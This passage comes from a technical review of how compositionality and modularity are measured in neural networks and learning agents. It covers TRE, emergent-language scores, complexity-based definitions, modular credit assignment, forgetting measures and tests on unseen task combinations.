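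The raw error also depends on scale, since multiplying all of B's codes by 10 raises its TRE to 10. One remedy is to use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two codes. Another is to divide the TRE by a baseline. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) uses the TRE for randomly assigned attributes as the baseline. If we shuffle agent B's four labels, the TRE is 1, 1.41 or 3, equally often. The average is 1.80, so B's ratio is 1/1.80, or 0.55.

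Andreas checked the measure against people's judgements of two-word phrases. People tended to rate phrases with a higher error as less compositional, with a correlation of −0.34. "Lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest errors, and "application form" had one of the lowest.

### Predicting a code left out of the fit

TRE fits the part vectors to the same codes that it scores. Predicting a code left out of the fit is harder. For agent A, adding the codes for the red door and the blue key, then subtracting the code for the red key, gives (1, 5), which is the correct code for the blue door. The same calculation for agent B also gives (1, 5), but its actual code for the blue door is (1, 9).

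Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran this test on embeddings, the vectors that language models produce for sentences. They took 2,458 sentences, each labelled with three or four concepts such as location or film genre, and averaged the embeddings for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each concept to the rest, and added the vectors for the missing combination's concepts to predict its average embedding. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairing of sentences and concepts 100 times.

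| Model | Cosine similarity, real | Cosine similarity, shuffled | Correct combination among the five nearest, real (%) | Same, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59 | 4 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57 | 4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52 | 5 |

All three models clearly beat the baseline. Llama 2 has the highest similarity but the smallest advantage over shuffling. An untrained version of the language model BERT shows why the baseline matters. It reached 0.988 with both real and shuffled pairs because its codes were so alike that any prediction came close.

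Guo and colleagues' baselines cast doubt on their conclusions that additive structure grows during training and drops in SBERT's last layer. BERT's similarity rose from 0.88 after 20,000 training steps to 0.95 after two million, but its advantage over the shuffled baseline shrank from 0.11 to 0.04. In SBERT's last layer, similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.78, but the baseline fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the advantage grew from 0.11 to 0.29. Retrieval of the correct combination fell only from 62% to 59%.

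The combinations were also held out only from the fit. The models processed every sentence as usual, and their training data may have included similar ones. The test therefore shows that their representations are partly additive, but not whether the models can handle combinations absent from training.

### Scoring the languages that agents invent

The messages that communicating agents exchange are a more visible kind of code. In a typical experiment, a speaker network sees an object and sends a string of symbols, and a listener network has to identify the object from the string. The symbols have no meaning at first, so the two networks invent a language as they train.

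Brighton and Kirby's topographic similarity (2006) is the usual score for such languages. It is the correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between how far apart their meanings are and how far apart their messages are. In the examples below, the distance between meanings is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between messages is the smallest number of symbols that must be replaced, inserted or deleted to turn one into the other.

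Two other common scores use entropy. For each position in the message, positional disentanglement measures how much information the symbol there gives about each attribute. It subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, divides by the position's entropy, and averages over positions. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement does the same with each symbol's count instead of the symbol at each position, so order doesn't matter.

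| Language | Red key | Red door | Blue key | Blue door | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | ax | ay | bx | by | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two words for red | ax | cy | bx | by | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Free word order | ax | ya | bx | by | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Scrambled colour | ax | by | ay | bx | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three languages are compositional because a listener who knows that a and c mean red, b means blue, x means key and y means door can decode every message. Synonyms lower the scores because a red key and a red door differ in one attribute, while ax and cy differ in both symbols. Free word order also lowers the two scores that depend on position. In the last language, the first symbol gives the object, but no symbol stands for a colour, since x goes with red when the object is a key and with blue when it is a door.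 Yet this language scores higher on positional disentanglement than the one with free word order.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) argues on these grounds that the standard scores measure regularity rather than composition. Human languages have many synonyms, and Basque allows several word orders, but both are compatible with composition. Conklin therefore measures each kind of variation separately. Synonymy, for instance, is the entropy of the symbols that can stand for a word, divided by the maximum possible entropy. In the second language above, which uses five symbols, synonymy is 1/log₂ 5 = 0.43 for red and 0 for blue.

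An average can also hide irregularity in the most frequent meanings. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) simulated languages that each generation of networks learned from the last. Meanings and messages were strings of bits. To score a language, they matched each bit of meaning with the message bit that left the least uncertainty about it, used each message bit only once, and subtracted the average uncertainty from 1. The scrambled language would score 0.5. The languages as a whole became almost perfectly compositional, but the messages for the most frequent meanings took much longer to become analysable into parts. Similarly, the common verb "to be" stays irregular in English.

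### One language, five scores

*CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) compared five scores on the same languages: the two disentanglement scores, adjusted mutual information, context independence and concept best matching. Adjusted mutual information measures how much whole messages reveal about whole phrases, corrected for chance. Context independence finds the word most closely tied to each concept, then multiplies the probability of the word given the concept by the probability of the concept given the word. Concept best matching finds the one-to-one pairing of words and concepts that fits the most messages.

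The objects had five attributes with ten possible values each. In one dataset, the speaker received the attributes separately. In the other, it received them as a QR code, in which no region of the picture corresponds simply to one attribute. The table gives the results of one run on each dataset.

| Score | Separate attributes | QR codes |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted mutual information | 1.00 | 1.00 |
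| Positional disentanglement | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Context independence | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Concept best matching | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The language for QR codes was not compositional. Two phrases that differed only in "ceramic" versus "leather" produced messages with no words in common. Adjusted mutual information still gave the language a perfect score, because it treats each message as an indivisible label, so any language with a different message for every phrase would get the same score. Positional disentanglement was misleadingly low for the language for separate attributes, where words had fixed meanings but no fixed positions.

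### Composition as short description

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from compression instead. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. They assume that the shortest program for a large set of codes Z first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each code and then applies a rule that turns sentences into codes. If W stands for the sentences, the compositionality of Z is

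C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

The numerator counts the sentences, the language they are written in, the rule, and corrections for the rule's errors. The denominator counts only the rule and the corrections. A high ratio means that a simple rule generates a rich set of codes.

Suppose an evaluator records 1,000 codes from an agent that knows ten colours and ten objects, all equally common. Naming one of the 100 pairs takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Each code takes 200 bits to write out, 100 for each half. The table leaves out the small cost of the language and the program.

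| How the agent stores its codes | Sentences (bits) | Rule (bits) | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half for the colour, one for the object | 6,644 | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 4.3 |
| An unrelated code for every pair | 6,644 | 100 × 200 = 20,000 | 1.3 |
| The same code for everything | 0 | 200 | 1 |

The agent in the last row, which has one code for everything, gets a perfect TRE of 0 because four suitable vectors reproduce that code exactly, but it gets the lowest possible score under this definition. The evaluator also no longer has to supply parts such as "red" and "key", because compression determines them, or ban complicated composition functions, because they lengthen the rule and so lower the ratio.

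Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on artificial codes whose generating programs they knew. When they divided codes of a fixed size into more parts, C(Z) rose and topographic similarity fell. Topographic similarity was highest for a vocabulary of one word, which can't express anything. These tests check the definition against its inventors' intuitions, which are not all obvious, such as the expectation that compositionality falls when each word's vector gets longer. In the first row of the table, doubling the length of the vectors lowers the ratio from 4.3 to 2.7, although the agent combines colours and objects exactly as before. The ratio also grows with the amount of data. With 10,000 recorded codes, the agent with an unrelated code for every pair would also score 4.3, so scores are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

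C(Z) can only be estimated for a real network. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and the search for the best sentences, language and rule grows exponentially. A practical compressor may not find the shortest description, and the resulting error can raise or lower the ratio. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a way to estimate the general version but leave its implementation to future work. A second version, in which the evaluator supplies the sentences, is easier to estimate but can't be used to discover the parts.

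A follow-up paper, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026), defines a measure of the structure that appears only when parts are combined. For example, if two programs each contain the same block of code once, turning it into a shared function saves space only after the programs are joined. The new measure is the number of extra bits needed to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of its parts. It is also incomputable, and it was first applied to strings and images rather than agents.

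### Does a high score predict generalisation?

Andreas trained 100 pairs of speakers and listeners and held back a third of the possible inputs. Pairs whose languages had a lower TRE showed a smaller gap between their reward on familiar inputs and on new ones (r = 0.50). But they also received less reward overall (r = 0.57), mainly because many of their languages were trivial, such as one that used the same message for everything. A pair that fails on familiar inputs can't do much worse on new ones, so a small gap is poor evidence of generalisation. A low TRE also wasn't necessary for doing well on new inputs. Two pairs whose languages had TREs of 4.30 and 2.96 received almost the same reward on them, 0.61 and 0.59.

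Conklin's experiments suggest that regularity helps up to a point. The networks exchanged messages about a set of 15,625 simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb and an object. Networks of different sizes averaged 73% to 82% on a test built to contain unfamiliar combinations. Their languages had a topographic similarity of only 0.14 to 0.21, compared with 0.62 for a perfectly regular language in the same setting. More regular languages generalised better early in training, but this relationship later faded. Conklin concludes that the languages must be compositional because they generalise. That may be right, but if compositionality is defined as success on new combinations, the same results can't show that it causes that success.

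Carmeli and colleagues found that concept-matching scores tracked accuracy in some cases but not in others. Some of their agents learned single concepts first and then described objects with separate attributes without further training. Their accuracy and concept-matching score were both perfect. On QR codes, the same procedure gave 48% accuracy and a score of 0.52. However, agents with a more conventional communication channel, trained directly on whole phrases, reached 99% accuracy on new phrases with a score of 0.23. Their listener only had to pick the right object from 21 candidates, which often requires only part of the description.

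More generally, we should expect a loose connection because these scores describe only a code, and the agent's behaviour depends equally on the layers that read it. An agent with perfectly additive codes could still have a separate response for each trained pair, like the kitchen agent with the switchboard, so these scores can't replace removal tests or tests on new combinations.

### Predicting errors from angles

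A single score for a whole network can't show which combinations of concepts will fail. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict these failures from the angles between concepts. Suppose the direction for red is (1, 0) and the one for key is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. The code for "red key" is their sum, (1.5, 0.87). If a later layer multiplies this code by the red direction to measure the amount of red, as the spread-parts agent does for slicing, it gets 1.5 instead of 1, because part of "key" counts as red. The code is hard to read even though it is additive, with a TRE of 0. A layer that took both directions into account could correct for the overlap, but noise makes the correction less reliable.

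Compositional interference measures how much the directions representing the concepts in a combination overlap. For each direction, the evaluator adds up the absolute cosines of its angles with the others and divides by the total number of directions in the combination. The score is the highest result. For two concepts, it is half the absolute cosine, so directions 60 degrees apart score 0.25 and perpendicular directions score 0. The evaluator estimates the directions from inputs that contain the concepts separately, after subtracting the average activity for inputs of the same general type.

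Lu and colleagues first trained small transformers on SCAN, the written commands described earlier, and found that the models made more errors on commands with higher interference. They then tested language models on two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, keeping only those whose separate steps the model could answer. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy across the groups was −0.855 in Llama-3.2-3B. Interference also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in other languages, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model stores facts directly in Chinese and has nothing to combine.

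Grouping averages out the differences between individual questions, so the correlation for single questions is probably weaker. The method also partly relies on tests on combinations, since Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure. They measured the angles without changing them, so concepts with similar codes may be hard to combine for some other reason. An experiment that moved two directions apart and then counted the errors would help settle this.

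## Testing whether one decision can be relearned without disturbing others

The tests so far examine a network with fixed weights. They can't show whether an agent could relearn one decision and keep the rest, because that also depends on how training changes the weights. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats modularity as a property of the learning process as well as of the finished network. In its example, one cook heats the tortillas for a burrito, another adds the meat and a third wraps it. If the meat makes customers ill, only the cook who adds it should change what they do. But if the complaints affect all three cooks, the first may stop heating the tortillas.

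### Parts that share no information

Chang and colleagues define independence using Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the shortest-program length introduced earlier. Each part of an agent is a function, which we can write out as a string of code and weights. The information that two strings share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Suppose a slicing function and a washing function take 1,000 bits each. If the shortest program for both takes 2,000 bits, they share nothing and are algorithmically independent. If both contain the same 400-bit routine, the joint program takes 1,600 bits and they share 400.

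Static modularity means that all of the agent's functions are independent of each other at a given moment. Dynamic modularity extends this to an agent that is still learning:

I(new fⱼ : new fₖ | x, f) = 0 for every pair of functions

Here f stands for the functions before the latest update, and x is the record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards in its latest run. Functions trained in the same environment share some history, so the definition covers only whether the latest update linked them further.

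The modularity constraint applies the same idea to the learning signals, which are the changes that training assigns to the function used at each step. Given x and f, these signals must share no information.

Chang and colleagues prove that an agent stays dynamically modular exactly when its functions start out independent and its learning signals always satisfy the constraint. They prove this one update at a time. Each update changes a function using only that function's own signals, and processing two unrelated strings separately can't create shared information, so independent functions with independent signals remain independent. But if the signals for washing and slicing share information, the update writes it into both functions, so giving each decision its own network isn't enough to keep the agent modular.

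### Checking the learning algorithm without training

Because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, Chang and colleagues restate the constraint as a question about a causal graph. The graph has a node for every quantity in a round of training, including intermediate results, and arrows from causes to effects. A function processes data while the agent acts, but becomes data when training changes it. The graph represents both roles by treating "apply this function to this input" as an operation that takes the function as one of its inputs.

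The modularity criterion requires x and f to d-separate the learning signals, meaning they block every path through which one signal could carry information about another. A hidden quantity that feeds into two signals leaves a path open. An evaluator can check the criterion from the algorithm's source code before training.

For example, suppose the kitchen robot has learned to wash (A), slice (B) and fry (C), and receives a reward of 1 at the end. Each action has its own function that produces a bid in every state, and a fixed rule selects an action from the bids. In a temporal-difference method, a bid estimates the total future reward, so the winning bid at each of the three steps is 1. The recipe then changes so that the last step should be boiling (D) instead of frying. The robot washes, slices and fries as usual, and receives no reward.

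A single-step temporal-difference method moves each winning bid towards the reward plus the highest bid at the next step. The learning signal is

δ = reward + highest next bid − current bid

This gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for washing and for slicing, and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for frying, so only the frying function changes. Multi-step methods add later errors to the signals for earlier steps. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can use a multi-step method that shrinks an error by a fixed factor for each step back. The table uses a factor of 0.95, as in the experiments described below, and ignores discounting.

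| Learning signal | Wash | Slice | Fry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step temporal difference | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Many steps, shrinking by 0.95 per step | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1 |
| Total reward of the whole run | −1 | −1 | −1 |

PPO is also a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. All such methods fail the criterion because the probabilities depend on a shared total, which must equal 1. Suppose that at the last step the robot fries with a probability of 0.7 and washes, slices or boils with a probability of 0.1 each. A signal of −1 then lowers the score for frying by 0.3 and raises the other three scores by 0.1 each. A mistake in frying has therefore changed the washing function, which the robot still needs for its first step.

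Single-step temporal-difference methods pass the criterion if no two steps in a run lead to the same state. When two steps lead to the same state, both signals depend on the same next bid. Passing is not enough for dynamic modularity if the functions share weights, as in DQN, which uses one network to estimate the values of all actions.

| Algorithm | Separate functions | Independent signals |
|---|---|---|
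| PPO | No | No |
| PPO with one network per action | Yes | No |
| DQN | No | Yes, without cycles |
| Q-learning with a table of values | Yes | Yes, without cycles |
| Cloned Vickrey society | Yes | Yes, without cycles |

### The cloned Vickrey society

The last algorithm in the table comes from *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020). It gives each action to a bidder with its own network. In every state, the highest bidder performs its action, pays the second-highest bid, and receives the reward plus the highest bid at the next step. In this type of auction, called a Vickrey auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect the price it pays, so each bidder does best by bidding what the state is worth to it. The paper proves that the bidders are in equilibrium when each bids the expected future reward of its action, and that this equilibrium produces the best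 overall policy.

The society needs two copies of each bidder to rule out bad equilibria. Suppose a state is worth 1 to one bidder and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. Neither gains by changing its bid, because the first pays nothing and the second would have to pay 100 to win. The worse action therefore keeps winning, and the previous winner overvalues its own action because it receives 100. With two copies, the winner pays its own bid. Its profit is then the reward plus the highest next bid minus its own bid, which is the single-step signal given above.

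Separate networks make reuse harder because each bidder has to learn separately what a mushroom looks like. They can also be slower to train. In the 2021 experiments, training on ten million samples took an average of six hours with the society and three with PPO.

### Changing one step of a learned sequence

Chang and colleagues tested whether dynamic modularity speeds up relearning. Their agents moved through a series of rooms, each containing a key to one of its doors. Opening the matching door led to the next room, and opening the last door earned the reward. After ten million training samples, they changed one correct decision and continued training. They tested nine such changes across three arrangements of decisions, with ten training runs for each algorithm.

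They compared the society with PPO and with a version of PPO that had a separate network for each action. The society needed about as much data as the others to learn the original tasks but adapted faster in all nine transfer tests. The gap was largest when the sequence A, B, C changed to A, B, D. In that test, PPO needed 13.9 times as many samples as the society to reach and keep a near-optimal return, and PPO with separate networks needed 6.1 times as many. The version with separate networks unlearned the correct decisions in the first two rooms and had to relearn them, as expected from the many-step signals in the table above.

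By these numbers, separate networks alone made PPO about 2.3 times more efficient. The remaining factor of 6.1 can't all be credited to independent signals, because the society also learns values instead of probabilities and selects actions by auction. A society trained on many-step signals would have been a useful control.

A second experiment gave a different result. The agents learned a task that required A and then C, switched to one that required B and then D, and then returned to the first. The society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well as the society. The forgetting here seems to have been caused by the shared network rather than the shared signals.

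An earlier navigation test in the 2020 paper measured the disturbance more directly. When the reward moved from a green goal to a blue one, fewer of the society's weights changed, and they changed by less, than in a monolithic agent choosing among the same skills. Chang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

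### What the criterion leaves out

The criterion guarantees independence only within a single update. If the bid for frying falls from 1 to 0.5, the next signal for slicing is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, even though slicing was correct. The robot will still slice as long as the bid for slicing remains the highest. Because a function can change without changing the decision, an evaluator should record both.

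The analysis only covers runs without cycles, which excludes much ordinary behaviour, such as a robot retrying a failed grasp. Even in the experiments above, opening the wrong door left the agent in the same room, so only successful runs were guaranteed to have no cycles. The analysis also requires a limited number of actions, each with its own function, so it doesn't cover the original kitchen robot, which chooses a speed and a force from a continuous range.

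The theory is asymptotic. Its equations hold up to a constant that matters less as the strings get longer, but for a small network that constant could exceed all the information in the weights.

Another problem is that anyone with the old functions and the full record could compute every learning signal by running the algorithm's fixed source code. The signals then contain almost no further information to share, so almost any deterministic algorithm would satisfy the constraint if it were taken literally. The criterion can distinguish between algorithms because Chang and colleagues assume faithfulness, meaning that strings are independent only if the graph separates them. In practice, the criterion is probably best read as a check for shared intermediate quantities that could spread an error.

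The criterion is also binary, so it doesn't measure how much a shared quantity matters. Because it ignores what the agent learns from its data, an algorithm that fails the criterion may still produce an agent that can relearn one decision without disturbing the others. Evaluators therefore need to retrain one decision and measure how the others change, regardless of the result from the graph.

### Transfer and forgetting over many tasks

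When an agent learns a long series of tasks, evaluators usually measure disturbance over whole tasks instead of single decisions. Mendez and Eaton list three goals for such an agent: using earlier tasks to learn new ones faster (forward transfer), keeping or improving its performance on earlier tasks, and limiting the growth of its memory. Improvement on earlier tasks is called backward transfer, and decline is called forgetting.

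A common score for forgetting is negative backward transfer. For each task k, it compares success just after training on that task, cₖ,ₖ, with success after each later task t:

NBTₖ = average over later tasks t of (cₖ,ₖ − cₖ,ₜ)

Suppose a robot succeeds at washing 90% of the time after learning it, 60% after learning to slice and 70% after learning to fry. Its score for washing is the average drop from 90%, which is (30 + 20)/2 = 25 percentage points. If its success rate for slicing stays at 80% after it learns to fry, its score for slicing is 0, and the average over the two tasks is 12.5. An agent that never learns anything also scores 0, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rates.

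In *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition*, Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton (2022) applied measures of this kind to an agent with built-in modules. The agent learned 64 grid-world tasks, each combining one of four target colours, one of four object types and one of four ways the controls could work. It had four modules for each of these three components, and each policy used one module of each kind. The twelve modules could therefore cover all 64 tasks, and no new ones were added.

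Such an agent faces what *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a chicken-and-egg problem, because it must learn its modules and how to combine them at the same time. Mendez and colleagues separated the two:

1. Train the first few tasks on separate modules, so that every module starts with some useful knowledge.
2. For each new task, try every combination of modules for ten episodes and choose the best.
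3. Copy the chosen modules and train the copies on the task with PPO, leaving the originals unchanged.
4. Update the originals using stored data from the new task and from earlier tasks that use the same modules.

The agent learned new grid tasks faster than separate networks did and forgot nothing. It used 86,350 parameters, while the 64 separate networks together used 1,080,320. When told which modules to use, it also improved on earlier tasks. On 48 simulated robot-arm tasks it again learned faster, but updating the original modules reduced its success, which only partly recovered as it learned later tasks.

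PPO fails the modularity criterion, so the criterion can't explain why the agent forgot so little. One explanation is that PPO changed only copies of the modules, and the final step trained on old data alongside the new. Further experiments on the grid tasks support this. A monolithic method that had forgotten earlier tasks almost stopped forgetting them when its final step used the same kind of training on stored data. The modular network did much worse with a different replay method that updated it during each new task. On the robot tasks, however, the monolithic network with improved replay could not represent good policies for all the tasks. It had fewer parameters than the modular network (104,384 compared with 165,970), so limited capacity may have been part of the problem.

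The number of modules stayed fixed, but the agent stored 100,000 samples per task, or 6.4 million for the whole grid series. The search also takes longer with more modules. Four modules of each of three kinds give 64 combinations and require 640 trial episodes per task, while ten of each would give 1,000 combinations and require 10,000 episodes. An evaluator should report stored data and search time as well as the number of added modules.

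### Large networks that share their weights

No published study appears to have repeated the A, B, C test on a large network. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one task after another with a policy-gradient method and no protection against forgetting. The main model forgot almost nothing, even though the weights were shared and the signals were not independent, which violates both of Chang and colleagues' conditions.

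The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The table shows the results of changing one part of the setup at a time on one set of simulated tasks.

| Training | Final success (%) | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 |
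| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 |
| Small network instead of a large one | 13.1 | 11.4 |

The small network's forgetting score is probably low because it learned so little. On the same tasks, a method that gave each task separate parameters forgot nothing, by design, but the separation also prevented earlier tasks from helping with later ones. Its final success rate was 79.6%, slightly below the 81.2% for shared weights.

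Forgetting may be low partly because reinforcement learning trains on actions the agent already tends to take, so it changes the policy gradually. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting in language and robot models depended on how much training changed the policy's behavior on the new task, compared with the original policy. Reinforcement learning changed it less than supervised training did.

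Size may also reduce interference. Hu and colleagues measured how far the updates for a new task affect weights that matter for old knowledge:

E = (sum of f × g²) / (sum of g²)

For each weight, g is the push from the new task and f is the weight's importance to earlier training, scaled so that the largest f is 1. If the new task pushes an important weight (f = 1) by 1 and an unimportant one (f = 0) by 3, E is 1/10. E averaged 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one. E measures the degree of interference, which the modularity criterion can't do. But the scaling makes E sensitive to a single very important weight, so comparisons between networks are rough.

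Imitation learning still causes severe forgetting in large models unless they also train on some old data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) found that two such models' success rates on earlier tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points without stored data. When the models kept about 20% of the data from each earlier task, the change in success rates ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 7.

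Much of the lost skill was easy to recover. In one of the large models, retraining on an earlier task restored peak success in 6% to 11% of the original number of training steps, while a small network trained from scratch needed 33% to 187%. Negative backward transfer doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures success before any retraining. Chang and colleagues' return test measured the speed of relearning, so the same agents could rank differently on the two kinds of test.

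## Testing an agent on unseen combinations of familiar tasks

Retraining tests show whether an agent can change one part of its knowledge, but not whether it can recombine the parts. To test recombination, an evaluator gives the agent combinations it never saw in training, such as "slice mushroom" and "fry carrot" for the kitchen robot. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so it works equally well on modular and monolithic agents. Its result depends heavily on which combinations the evaluator excludes from training.

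### Building the test

1. List the factors that define a task and the values each can take, such as three actions and three foods.
2. Hold back some combinations, and check that every single value still appears in training.
3. Keep the held-back combinations out of every stage of training.
4. Check that the held-back tasks are possible, and no harder in themselves than the trained ones.
5. Test the agent on seen and unseen combinations under the same conditions, and report the two success rates separately.

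The third step matters when training has several stages. In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could perform a task that only other robots had demonstrated. Every robot and every task appeared in training, but the researchers kept the tested robot-task pairs out of both training stages. The model learned a shared code for actions in the first stage and the policy in the second.

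The fourth step matters because an agent can fail at an impossible task even if it can combine parts. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested only five of the nine untrained pairs of objects and targets, excluding pairs that might be infeasible or unusually difficult.

Results from Li and colleagues show why the two success rates should be kept separate. The table shows results for three policies trained in the ordinary way, to predict each robot's own joint commands.

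| Policy | Familiar robot–task pairs (%) | Unseen pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.1 | 17.0 |
| FastWAM | 82.9 | 9.7 |
| OpenWAM | 75.3 | 34.8 |

The policy that did worst on familiar pairs did best on unseen ones. If nine in ten test pairs had been familiar, π0.5 would have scored about 89% overall, which would have almost hidden its weakness on unseen pairs. A test like that can also hide an improvement. A new training method raised π0.5's success on unseen pairs to 33.6%, but its success on familiar pairs rose only from 97.1% to 97.4%. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test of humanoid robots, also found that rankings on familiar tasks did not fully predict rankings on new ones.

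### The 256 tasks of CompoSuite

*CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of simulated robot-arm tasks for this kind of test. Each task combines four factors, and each factor has four possible values, which gives 256 tasks. Researchers still use it, for example in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025).

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | IIWA, Jaco, Panda, Gen3 |
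| Object | Box, hollow box, dumbbell, plate |
| Obstacle | None, wall before the object, doorway before the object, wall before the goal |
| Objective | Pick and place, push, place on a shelf, drop in a trash can |

The values are meant to require different behaviour. The arm has to grasp a plate by its edge and a dumbbell by its bar, and the wall and the doorway block opposite routes to the object. To check this, the researchers gave trained agents a wrong description of the task. Success dropped substantially when the arm, object or objective was wrong, but much less when the obstacle was wrong. An unseen combination that differs from a trained one only in its obstacle is therefore a weak test. The researchers also found that at least one agent had some success on every task but one.

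Hussing and colleagues later recorded a million steps of behaviour on each task, at several levels of skill, and defined three ways to split the tasks.

| Split | Training tasks | Unseen tasks | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 224 chosen at random | 32 | Whether the agent can fill small gaps in dense coverage |
| Compositional | 76 with expert data and 148 with poorer data | 32 | Whether it can extract parts from good examples and use them where examples are poor |
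| Restricted | 1 with a chosen value, such as the IIWA arm, and 55 without it | The other 63 with that value | Whether it can reuse a part that it met in only one combination |

The split between training and test tasks strongly affected how well a monolithic network trained by behavioural cloning did on unseen tasks. With expert data and the uniform split, it succeeded on 87% of trained tasks and 73% of unseen ones. With the restricted split for the IIWA arm, it succeeded on 95% of trained tasks but only 2% of unseen ones. Modular networks usually did better on unseen tasks.

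In the compositional split, 76 tasks had expert data from agents with a 90% success rate, and the other 148 could have data from beginners with a success rate of about 1%. The average success rate in the data is then (76 × 90 + 148 × 1) ÷ 224, or about 31%. The policy cloned from this data succeeded on 7% of unseen tasks. When every task instead had data from an agent with a 30% success rate, the cloned policy succeeded on 21%. The average quality of the data was almost the same in both cases, so the agent had gained little from having expert examples of every part. Hussing and colleagues suggest that it learned something like an average policy instead of extracting the parts.

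The restricted split also reduces the training set from 224 tasks to 56. In the original CompoSuite experiments, a monolithic reinforcement learning agent succeeded on 41% of unseen tasks after training on 224 random tasks, 18% after training on 56 random tasks, and 9% in a restricted split with a single pick-and-place task. The smaller training set may therefore explain much of the drop.

Success also depended on the arm, which the 9% figure doesn't show. The agent succeeded on 30% of unseen pick-and-place tasks that used the same arm as its pick-and-place training, but only 3% of those that used another arm. Its pick-and-place skill was mostly specific to that arm.

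### Where the gap between seen and unseen tasks comes from

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the possible causes of failure into three. They considered tasks with several steps, such as putting an object in a container and then pressing a button. The full instruction l consists of one instruction for each step, l₁ to lₙ. The robot observes a situation z and takes an action a. Training has one probability distribution over l, z and a, called p, and testing has another, q.

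The generalisation gap is the average loss in testing minus the average loss in training. If no single loss exceeds M, the size of the gap is at most

M × (A + B + C)

where, for any one step i:

- A = sum over lᵢ of |q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)|. This is the shift in single instructions.
- B = average over lᵢ of the sum over l₋ᵢ of |q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)|. Here l₋ᵢ stands for all the other instructions, so this is the shift in how instructions are combined.
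- C = average over l of the total absolute difference between q(z, a | l) and p(z, a | l). This is the shift in situations and actions.

Both averages use the training frequencies. The proof factors each distribution into these three probabilities, replaces the test version of each probability with the training version, one at a time, and bounds the effect of each replacement.

Suppose the kitchen robot is trained on its seven commands equally often and tested on all nine equally often, and let lᵢ be the action. In training, washing makes up 3/7 of the commands, and slicing and frying make up 2/7 each. In testing, each makes up 1/3, so A is 2/21 + 1/21 + 1/21, or about 0.19. All three foods appear equally often with washing in training and testing, so washing adds nothing to B. For slicing, the training probabilities of carrot, potato and mushroom are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, compared with 1/3 each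 in testing, a total difference of 2/3. Frying gives the same figure, so B is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. If each command always starts from the same situation and has one correct response, C is 0 and the gap can't exceed about 0.57M.

The routine agent, which stores each command whole, might have the maximum loss M on both missing commands and zero loss on the others. Its gap would be 2M/9, or about 0.22M. The distinct-parts agent has no gap, but the bound is the same for both agents because it depends only on M and the data. An evaluator can therefore use the decomposition to see what might go wrong, but not to tell whether a particular agent has learned to compose.

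Wang and colleagues describe C as the change in situations and actions caused by new combinations. But the formula as written averages C over trained instructions only, so situations that arise under an entirely new instruction count towards B.

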